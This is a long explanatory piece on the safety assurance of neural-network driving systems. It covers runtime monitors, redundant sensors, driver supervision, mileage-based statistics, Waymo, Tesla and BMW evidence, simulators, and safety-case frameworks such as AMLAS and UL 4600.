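When a task has few inputs and a complete table of right answers, engineers can correct a network's errors instead of only limiting the damage. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for aircraft collision avoidance. The newest system's tables need at least 4 GiB of memory, but current aircraft computers have a few hundred megabytes. The researchers trained small networks to reproduce simplified versions of the tables, ran the networks on every entry, and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the program would first check this list of corrections, called a safety net, and would use the network only if the situation wasn't listed.

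The networks reproduced 99.65% of the entries for turning advice and 97.77% for climbing and descending, so roughly 7,500 and 810,000 entries need corrections. Including the corrections, the two systems take up 4.8 and 223 MiB. Their answers match the tables at every point in them, however bad the network is, because a worse network only needs more corrections. For a situation between two points, the program uses the nearest one, and the guarantee does not cover the effect of this rounding. A version for the full range of aircraft speeds and distances would be considerably larger.

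Camera images have no such table, so a car has to judge while driving whether its network is wrong.

### Choosing between two planners

Nvidia's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 car, runs two complete planners. One is Alpamayo, an end-to-end network, and the other is what Nvidia describes as a parallel classical safety stack. In a January 2026 speech transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that nobody can know the learned planner is perfectly safe "until you drive it forever". Nvidia therefore spent six or seven years building the second planner, whose decisions engineers can trace.

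Huang describes a safety evaluator that lets Alpamayo drive when it is confident about the situation and otherwise returns control to the classical planner. Another Nvidia manager gives a slightly different account in 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry summit that September. In that account, both planners propose a path, and an arbitration layer assesses the two and picks one in real time. A PwC consultant at the same summit called combinations of rules and end-to-end networks the mainstream approach.

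The difference between these two accounts matters for safety because a network can be highly confident that a mattress is clear road. An evaluator that relied on the network's confidence would let the car drive on. An evaluator that checks each path against obstacles the classical planner has located could reject the path however confident the network was, but only if the planner had detected the mattress. Huang said that every line of the system's code is safety certified, which is good evidence against programming errors but does not show that the sensors and algorithms will detect every object.

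Arbitration is also harder than switching in Simplex, because both paths may be reasonable. If one planner wants to pass a stopped van and the other wants to wait behind it, an arbiter that alternates between them could leave the car halfway out of its lane. Nvidia's public descriptions contain no figures for how often the arbiter chooses the worse path.

### Detecting errors that look normal

When a network misses a pedestrian, the planner receives an ordinary list of objects, with nothing to indicate that one is missing. *TRIM* (2026) calls this a silent failure. One way to catch such failures is to look for unfamiliar inputs. A detector can compare the network's internal activity on the current image with its activity on the training data, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. *TRIM* uses a related method for lidar, tracking internal activity over several frames to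 predict missed objects. This worked better than using a single frame.

The detector raises many false alarms if its threshold is low, and misses more errors or detects them later if it is high. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures this trade-off for a detector that looks for a change in the car's errors when predicting other vehicles' movements. Its two main measures are the delay before an alarm and the mean time between false alarms, which is 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. At 30 images a second, a false alarm on one image in 10,000 means one every five and a half minutes. One false alarm every 100 hours requires a rate below one in 10 million images. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but at 80 km/h the car travels 11 m in each extra half second.

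Another approach checks whether a network's outputs make sense over time, without inspecting its internals. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) required anything a detector classifies as a pedestrian within 30 m to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In one simulated run, low sun made a pedestrian vanish from the network's output for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian that close could not have disappeared.

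In 100 difficult runs the network broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. These results are good, but the samples are small, so the monitor's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs, which would mean a false alarm about every 28 minutes if each run lasted a minute.

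The two misses show a more basic limit, since in both the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover statues. It would not have covered Elaine Herzberg either, because Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule against mistaking pedestrians for statues. Engineers can test such a rule in a simulator, which records what each object really is, but a car on the road would need another source of that information to apply the rule.

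The harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds. Emergency braking on a clear motorway is dangerous, while a slightly longer following distance is only annoying. Engineers can therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and a high one for stopping.

### Two votes out of three

Redundant sensors provide some of that other information. Werling and colleagues give the simple example of a car that has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian, so a single miss can't prevent braking and a single false detection can't cause it. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians.

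A sensor that has missed nobody so far may still miss somebody tomorrow. Werling and colleagues therefore estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), which follows from treating every possible rate as equally likely before the test:

p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002, p₃ = 3/1,002

The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If their misses are independent, the probability of this is the sum over the three pairs, minus a correction because the sum counts the case where all three miss three times:

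p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is one failure in about 91,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing only the whole system, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 times as many.

The saving depends on the misses being independent. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 happens in fog so thick that both the camera and the lidar miss the pedestrian. The radar may still detect the person, but one vote is not enough. The probability of failure becomes:

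10⁻⁴ + (1 − 10⁻⁴) × 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

This is about ten times worse, and nine out of ten failures now happen in fog, so improving the sensors in clear weather would hardly help. The original test would probably not have revealed the problem, since there is a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) that 1,000 encounters include no such fog.

Causes other than fog can also affect several sensors at once. Werling and colleagues mention that both radar and lidar can have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, and that rain shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles while lengthening the distance it needs to stop. Networks can also learn the same errors. If the training data for all three sensors contains too few wheelchairs, all three may miss a person in a wheelchair. In the example design, engineers train each sensor's network on separately collected data, which helps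 only if the collections do not have the same gaps.

A monitor can restore much of the benefit of redundancy that a shared cause of failure removes. If the car recognised 95% of the thick fog early enough to slow down or stop, the probability of failure would fall to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ (0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + 1.1 × 10⁻⁵). BMW's Level 3 system, which drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, combines voting with a fallback. Its main planner uses all the sensors together, but if the car violates safety limits calculated from at least two separate sensor channels, the system switches to a safe fallback path.

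### The driver as a safeguard

In a Level 2 car the last backup is the driver, who doesn't share the network's training data and can recognise an unusual obstacle such as a mattress. But the driver needs time to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on handing control back to drivers, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. That input is pressing a button in some experiments and putting hands back on the wheel in others, so their results are hard to compare.

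A driver can respond quickly to a takeover request and still respond badly. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) points out that a driver has to notice the request, understand it, look at the road, choose an action, carry it out and steady the car. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second may not yet know which way to turn it. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) says the outcome also depends on factors such as fatigue, other activities, weather, heavy traffic and the timing of the request. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites research in which alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state improved takeovers.

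An alert can't help with a silent failure, because the car doesn't detect the failure and so doesn't issue one. The driver then has to notice that the car is not braking. The operator in the Tempe crash was watching television instead. Two years earlier, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver assistance had hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB found that in 37 minutes of Autopilot use, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. These cases show how supervision fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because investigators study crashes and not the many trips on which a driver intervened in time.

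The Tesla's system estimated the driver's attention from the force on the steering wheel, which the investigators considered a poor measure, since people can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly. NVIDIA advertises driver monitoring that detects drowsiness and distraction. Such a monitor has the same trade-off between delay and false alarms as one that monitors a network. If it warns the driver after three seconds of looking away, a car at 110 km/h has already travelled 92 m. It also can't easily detect that a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

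### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

Improving the system can make the driver a worse backup. Take two invented systems and a person who drives 11,000 km a year:

| | Weaker system | Better system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance per dangerous error | 1,000 km | 100,000 km |
| Errors this driver meets | 11 a year | 1 in 9 years |
| Share the driver catches | 99.9% | 80% |
| Distance per uncaught error | 1,000,000 km | 500,000 km |

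The better system makes a hundredth as many errors as the weaker one, yet the car is twice as dangerous with it, because a driver who has seen nothing go wrong for nine years no longer expects an error. The driver would have to catch 90% of the better system's errors for the car to be as safe as it is with the weaker system, and 95% for it to be twice as safe. How many errors real drivers would catch can't be calculated from these figures.

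Long periods of automated driving with little to do make people sleepier and less ready to take over, according to evidence cited in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*. The paper describes 20 minutes of monotonous driving as appropriate for studying this effect. Ola Källenius, the chief executive of Mercedes-Benz, tested the system built with Nvidia for more than an hour in fairly heavy traffic without interruption, and said that the car felt as if it were on rails, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). This speaks well of the system, but such an experience also teaches a driver to relax.

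Makers reply that they don't rely on the driver alone. Källenius said a company need not be first to market but has to make sure its product is robust. Nvidia's cars have the classical planner and driver monitoring as well as a supervising driver, and the driver can steer together with the system. Werling and colleagues argue that limits on steering and braking leave a Level 2 driver only milder errors to handle.

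That argument is convincing when the car drifts gently out of its lane, because the driver can feel the drift and correct it. It is weaker when the car fails to brake for a stationary obstacle, because limiting the steering force does not help and the driver cannot feel that anything is wrong before looking up.

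## How many miles show that a car is safe enough

Backups make crashes rarer, but no car can avoid every crash. A carmaker therefore has to choose an acceptable level of risk and show that its car stays within it. The most direct way is to drive enough miles to measure the risk statistically. For the risk of death, this takes so many miles that a company can realistically drive them only after putting the car into service.

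### What counts as safe enough

Waymo's stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which Werling and colleagues describe as a common definition of "safe". This goal includes no number, so Waymo decides how much remaining risk is reasonable. It breaks the possible hazards down, sets acceptance criteria and checks the evidence against them before release. Outsiders can't judge the goal without seeing those criteria.

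A more concrete target is a careful human driver. Waymo measures its cars' collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. This target permits a crash that an attentive driver could not have prevented, for instance when somebody steps out five metres ahead, but not one that such a driver would have avoided, however good the car's overall record is. According to *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, a July 2026 report in the German trade magazine Autohaus, UN members have agreed on approval rules that require autonomous cars to be at least as safe as a human, which leaves open how careful that human is.

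BMW used a "positive risk balance", meaning that switching the system on must reduce harm on average. For each level of injury, the requirement is:

k × injuries per hour with the system < injuries per hour with human drivers

The factor k is greater than 1 and provides a safety margin. Because the condition applies to each level separately, fewer bruises can't make up for more deaths. The condition permits new kinds of crash, as long as enough of the old kinds disappear. It also permits a car that drives worse than a sober, attentive person, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

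Sober drivers can have a much lower fatal crash rate than the average for all drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, cites figures in which alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal US crashes. Suppose that drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles, a number invented for this example. Everyone else then has 59% of the fatal crashes in 98% of the miles, a rate of about 60% of the average. A car with 70% of the average rate would save lives if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it would be more dangerous than the sober ones. According to Waymo, nobody has good figures for the miles that impaired drivers cover, which makes it hard to calculate a crash rate for careful drivers.

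Waymo supports the lower target by citing a different RAND study, which modelled the effects of releasing automated cars early. It found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument holds only if the cars are at least slightly safer, and a small improvement is the hardest to show with mileage.

### Three divided by the rate

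Suppose that a car is involved in R deaths per mile and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − R. For n miles it is (1 − R)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−Rn) when R is tiny. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below R, the maker needs a death-free run so long that a car with rate R would complete it only 5% of the time:

e^(−Rn) = 0.05

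n = −ln(0.05) ÷ R ≈ 3 ÷ R

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10 in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), which gives about 272 million miles, or 438 million km. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles if it held for the whole year.

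These distances assume that nobody dies during the test. One death raises the required distance at the 2025 rate to about 431 million miles, but it does not prove that the car is worse than a human driver.

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles. Waymo drove about 144 million miles in the nine months to June 2026, and at that rate would need less than a year and a half. But Waymo could drive that many miles only because it was already carrying passengers in several cities.

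Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the distance in the formula, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The national rate includes freeways, lorries and motorcycles, while Waymo's published comparison covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo also considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

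A maker usually wants to show that its car is safer than human drivers, and must allow for some crashes during the test. Suppose the car's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate. Over 11.3 billion miles, about 124 deaths would be expected with human drivers at the 2013 rate, and about 99 with the car. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, which is about 10 here. The difference of 25 deaths is therefore about two and a half times the random variation, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence.

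Write H for the human death rate and A for the improvement, so that A is 0.2 for a 20% reduction. The required distance is:

n = 2.49² × (1 − A) ÷ (A² × H)

Because A is squared in the denominator, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. For a 5% improvement Kalra and Paddock calculated 215 billion miles, which would take their 100 cars nearly 10,000 years. Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so they need far fewer miles:

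| What the maker wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A company can therefore learn fairly soon whether its cars injure fewer people. It can't assume that deaths fall by the same proportion, because the crashes that kill people may differ from those that cause minor injuries.

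The human death rate also changes while the miles are being counted. It fell from 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025. A car with a rate of 1.13 would have been 5% better than human drivers in 2024 but slightly worse than human drivers in 2025.

### Changing the software during the count

The formula assumes the car has the same death rate from the first mile to the last. A software update breaks this assumption. Suppose a company drives 272 million miles without a death, split equally among ten successive versions of its software. If it counts only the latest version's 27.2 million miles, the formula gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 27.2 million, or 11 deaths per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate.

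Combining the versions gives the lower limit of 1.1, but only for their average, so nine excellent versions and one with a rate of 11 would also meet it. After a small change to the route display, the old evidence probably still applies. But after the company retrains the driving network, it can't tell from the mileage how much of it does.

Waymo combines all its driverless miles because, it says, splitting them by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. It also says that researchers routinely combine several manufacturers' systems when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and that most of its miles are recent because its fleet has grown quickly. These are good reasons to combine the miles when asking whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far. The combined miles don't show whether the next version is safe, and Waymo relies on tests of each release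 for that.

### Waymo's record

The strongest evidence from actual driving is Waymo's comparison, which covers the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
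| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. They amount to 841 fewer crashes involving any injury than the benchmark would predict for the same distance.

Waymo built the benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage figures for the areas where it operates. It kept only passenger vehicles and the types of road its cars use, and left out freeways, so the comparison doesn't help judge Waymo's freeway driving, which California stopped in November 2026. Waymo also had to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A benchmark of crashes per mile would make a robotaxi that also crashed after 100 miles look twice as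 bad as those drivers.

Two adjustments raise the human rate. Waymo assumes that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The second adjustment weights each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes. Waymo could not adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

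*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion with another method. Operators of driverless cars must report many minor scrapes to the federal regulator, while people often don't report theirs. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several operators and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Those 64 crashes, over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, amounted to 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

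Results for single cities vary more. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 3% more, but this figure means very little because it is based on two Waymo crashes.

The estimated reduction in San Francisco also depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 for the whole urban area. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9. The same correction makes the two benchmarks nearly equal in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so most of the remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes from weighting Waymo's benchmark by where its cars drive. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 90% below its own benchmark and would still be 64% below a benchmark of 1.9. If Waymo drives mainly on the most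 dangerous streets, its own benchmark is fairer.

Some outcomes are still too rare to judge. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, which is compatible with anything from 62% fewer than human drivers have to almost four times as many. Waymo's newer data, with more than five times the mileage, contains 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected from the benchmark, which is enough to conclude that Waymo has fewer. But for head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, Waymo had 9 against an expected 13, a difference that could still be due to chance.

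### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has a convincing reply to the claim that empty cars explain most of its result. Critics point out that a driverless car often has nobody inside to injure, and nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no occupants. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries.

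*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses federal reports from all operators to compare how often crashes injure somebody. Among fairly serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars, 44% of those involving occupied driverless cars, and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers in how often a crash injures somebody. This doesn't affect the finding that Waymo has fewer crashes.

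Another suspicion is that driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit from behind. In the rear-end crashes that Jang studied, the driverless car ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Either abrupt braking or good driving could produce that ratio, but crash rates per mile help to tell them apart. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. That estimate rests on 13 crashes and just misses statistical significance, but it does not support the suspicion. Waymo's advantage is still smallest in front-to-rear crashes, with 48% fewer injury crashes, compared with 96% fewer at intersections.

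The most important objection is still about which human drivers to compare against. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless service "safe", partly because the human rate includes impaired and aggressive drivers. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on today's traffic, for which all drivers are the right comparison. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models. This suggests that Waymo's lower claim rate owes little to having better cars, but the study didn't compare Waymo with careful drivers alone.

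Nobody can repeat these calculations for most of Waymo's competitors, because US law doesn't require them to publish their mileage. Jang's method doesn't need mileage data, but without it the method can't show whether a company's cars crash more often than human drivers.

### Tesla's substitute for crashes

Tesla had much less mileage when it sought European approval for Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 system. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes the study that Tesla says it shared with European regulators that April. Tesla compared its professional drivers using the system with ordinary owners driving their Teslas manually. The owners had driven hundreds of millions of miles, and the professionals only tens or hundreds of thousands.

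At the US rates that RAND used, human drivers would average about 0.003 deaths and 0.23 reported injuries in 300,000 miles. They would drive that far without a reported injury 79% of the time, so a clean record over the same distance would be little evidence that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers.

Tesla therefore counted behaviour it treated as a sign of danger: honking, infrequent use of the indicators, rapid acceleration or braking, automatic emergency braking and hard cornering. Such behaviour occurs far more often than crashes, which makes it an attractive substitute, but it is useful only if less of it reliably means fewer crashes.

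Seven traffic researchers who examined the study for Reuters did not think Tesla had shown this. They considered honking and indicator use poor measures of crash risk. Hard braking can be a better measure, but its relationship to crash rates isn't well established either. For a system like this, less hard braking could even mean more risk, because a car that fails to detect a stationary lorry doesn't brake hard before hitting it.

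The researchers also objected to the use of professional drivers, who know the system better than ordinary owners do. At Level 2, the result reflects both the system and the driver supervising it, so a skilled driver makes the system look better. All seven said the study contained no evidence for Tesla's main claim, that the system prevents fatal crashes. Tesla had not sought outside peer review and didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions about the research. A study of this design can't show whether the system is safer than manual driving.

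### How BMW avoided proof by mileage

For BMW's Level 3 traffic-jam system, Werling and colleagues rejected the plan to finish a car and then measure its failure rate on the road. They call this the "approval trap" because it needs a large fleet and many years. In their example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. By the rule of three (3 divided by the rate), a direct demonstration would take 20 million hours of driving without such an injury.

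BMW instead divided the risk into parts that engineers can measure. For a short event, such as another car cutting in, the calculation is:

injuries per hour = cut-ins per hour × chance of reacting too late × chance that this causes a collision × chance that the collision injures somebody

Suppose that cars cut in once every 10 hours, that half of all late reactions end in a collision, and that one collision in 1,000 causes a severe injury, because speeds in a traffic jam are low. If BMW allowed 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour from this scenario, the system could react too late in:

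10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.0002

The car may react late to at most one cut-in in 5,000. (All these figures are invented.) Engineers could demonstrate this with about 15,000 cut-ins without a late reaction, which would take 150,000 hours of ordinary driving. If they waited for injuries instead, they would need 300 million hours. The other factors in the calculation come from customers' cars, simulations and accident statistics.

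The engineers can also measure each component separately, as with the three sensors that vote on whether to brake. They estimate how often each component fails, how large its errors are, and how both depend on conditions such as the weather. They record how uncertain each estimate is.

A simulation then combines these estimates. Each run draws random values for quantities such as the gap the other car leaves, its speed and the error in the measured distance, then calculates whether the cars collide and how likely an injury is. A million simulated cut-ins with a failure rate of one in 5,000 would contain about 200 late reactions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. That margin covers only random variation between runs, so more runs would not correct a wrong assumption, such as sensor errors set at half their real size.

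The engineers therefore also test which assumptions matter. In the cut-in formula, doubling any factor doubles the risk, so they should usually improve the least certain estimate first. If they know the number of cut-ins to within 10% but the chance of reacting too late could be five times higher than estimated, they should collect more data on reactions. If the estimate is already precise and the risk is still too high, more data won't help and they have to improve the system. BMW releases the system only if the total risk over all scenarios meets the target. It then monitors the cars for differences from the model and can temporarily disable the system on particular stretches of road.

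This approach makes much better use of data than waiting for crashes, but the calculated risk leaves out any scenario that the engineers haven't listed. The simulation also leaves out ordinary software bugs, which BMW tries to prevent by following ISO 26262. A slow traffic jam without pedestrians is a relatively easy case, and a city taxi would need many more scenarios. Werling and colleagues made their published numbers somewhat less realistic to keep the examples clear, so outsiders can follow the method but cannot check the risk estimate for the actual car.

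### When to believe a simulator

A simulator needs to reproduce how often situations arise in real traffic, as well as the situations themselves. If a car crashes in three of 1,000 difficult test situations, engineers can't calculate its crashes per mile without knowing how common each situation is. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator of the same name that addresses this by generating continuous, naturalistic traffic. In about 6,000 runs, the planning part of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, crashed about once every 240 miles. The average human driver crashes about once every 540,000 miles, according to the paper.

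*TeraSim* presents this plausible-looking figure as validation of the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but validation would require comparing it with the program's crash rate on real roads. The simulator also gave the planner the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

Reconstructing real crashes is another way to make simulations realistic. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. In the simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many mistakes that kill people today, but reconstructions of human drivers' crashes can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause.

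The most useful check of a simulator is to compare its predictions of a common event with road data that wasn't used to build it. If it predicts 40 hard-braking events per 1,000 hours and the test cars record 120, engineers know within weeks that the model is wrong, without waiting for a crash. This check works even if hard braking doesn't predict deaths. Engineers should make the comparison separately for night, rain and heavy traffic, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. A simulator that predicts common events well can still be wrong about rare ones. For example, it can reproduce ordinary braking perfectly but get the sensor errors wrong for a pedestrian in low sun, so engineers also need real measurements from dangerous conditions.

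## The safety case and the regulator's approval

Tests, proofs, monitors and mileage each provide part of the evidence that a car is safe, and somebody has to decide whether together they are enough. Companies set out their answer in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power wrote safety cases long before carmakers did. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes a fact. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim.

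Older safety cases relied on precise specifications and on components whose behaviour engineers understood. A neural network for driving has neither, so its safety case depends much more on statistics and on judgements about data.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a company wants to use a camera-based pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi. The top claim is that the detector is good enough for the taxi to brake in time for pedestrians in its path. The context states what the claim covers: one version of the network, one camera in one position, and dry city streets by day and night at up to 80 km/h. If the company changes any of these, it has to check the argument again. Four sub-claims support the top claim (the figures are invented):

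| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | The taxi is safe enough if the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians within 50 m, because lidar and radar catch most of the rest | Hazard analysis, braking calculations, and a simulation of how misses affect the risk |
| Data | The test set represents the people and conditions the taxi will meet | Counts for 108 combinations of light, distance, age and clothing |
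| Performance | The network misses at most 1% of pedestrians in each combination | 300 encounters per combination without a miss |
| Monitoring | The taxi slows down or stops when the detector is unreliable | Tests with a dirty camera, rain and a failed processor |

The top claim follows only if all four sub-claims are true.

To save time labelling its images, the company had an earlier network draw a box around each pedestrian and human annotators check the boxes. If that network missed somebody in dark clothes and the annotator didn't notice, the person has no label in the test set. The new network may well miss the same person, and the test will not count it as an error. If 2% of adults in dark clothes at night are missing from the labels, the true miss rate for that group could be 2% even though the test recorded no misses.

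In *Assurance 2.0*, a framework for writing such arguments, a doubt like this is called a defeater. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers have to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The engineers could use lidar recordings to find people without the earlier network's help. If they found 1,000 adults in dark clothes this way and all of them were in the labels, the missing share would probably be below 0.3%. The detector could still miss up to about 1.3% of the group, so the company would have to weaken its claim or run more tests.

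### AMLAS, UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building this kind of argument about a component trained on labelled examples. It has six stages. In each one, engineers collect evidence and fit it into a ready-made argument pattern. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe the stages, which would apply to the pedestrian detector roughly like this:

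| Stage | What the engineers do | Pedestrian detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Safety scoping | Describe the whole system and decide which safety requirements the component must meet | It must report pedestrians early enough for the taxi to stop |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into terms that machine learning engineers can use | At most 1% missed within 50 m |
| 3. Data management | Write and justify data requirements, then collect the data | The 108 combinations, with separate training and test data |
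| 4. Model learning | Train the network, test it internally and log the decisions | A record of the versions tried and the reasons for choosing one |
| 5. Model verification | Check the chosen network against the stage 2 requirements | 300 new encounters per combination |
| 6. Model deployment | Test the network inside the system and log its errors | Trials with the taxi's own brakes and monitors |

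The data requirements in stage 3 cover four properties. Relevance means the data matches the place of use, for instance because it comes from the same model of camera. Accuracy means the labels are right. Balance concerns the number of examples of each kind, and completeness means the data covers the whole operating domain. If the network fails in stage 5, the engineers may have to go back to stage 3 and collect more data.

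AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, so the safety case for the whole car has to justify them. A detector for Uber's test car could therefore have passed all six stages of AMLAS even though Uber had no adequate requirement about jaywalkers. Chen and colleagues add that AMLAS concentrates on development and that engineers have few tools to automate the work.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, covers the safety case for the whole product. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) cite an interpretation of the standard in which the safety case comes first and product development builds on it. In their experience, carmakers more often write the safety argument at the end, which ISO 26262 can be read as permitting. They prefer an older scheme in which engineers write a preliminary version after reviewing the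 requirements, an interim version after the first design and tests, and a full version before the product enters service.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It extends ISO 26262 to cars in which the driver is no longer the backup, and includes ISO 21448's treatment of harm that occurs without a fault. It is consistent with ISO/PAS 8800 on trained components. It also covers the period after release, including monitoring, incident handling, and repeat verification when the software changes.

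### Safety cases for end-to-end driving

Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the British company Wayve, applied Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's driving system, in which a single network does all the driving. They divide the argument into three parts, covering requirements, testing and the period after release, and then into 15 steps. For each step they ask about the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and about how the company measures the quality of each. This produces at least 150 small arguments, which they manage in spreadsheets.

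Three parts of the case are described in detail: the documents and data behind the requirements, the people who test the system, and the methods for monitoring and updating it. The evidence about the testers consists of their CVs, which assessors compare with the qualifications and experience each job needs. This is reasonable evidence that Wayve has suitable testers. But even a complete set of such evidence would only describe how a company works, and showing that the car is safe would also require results from driving.

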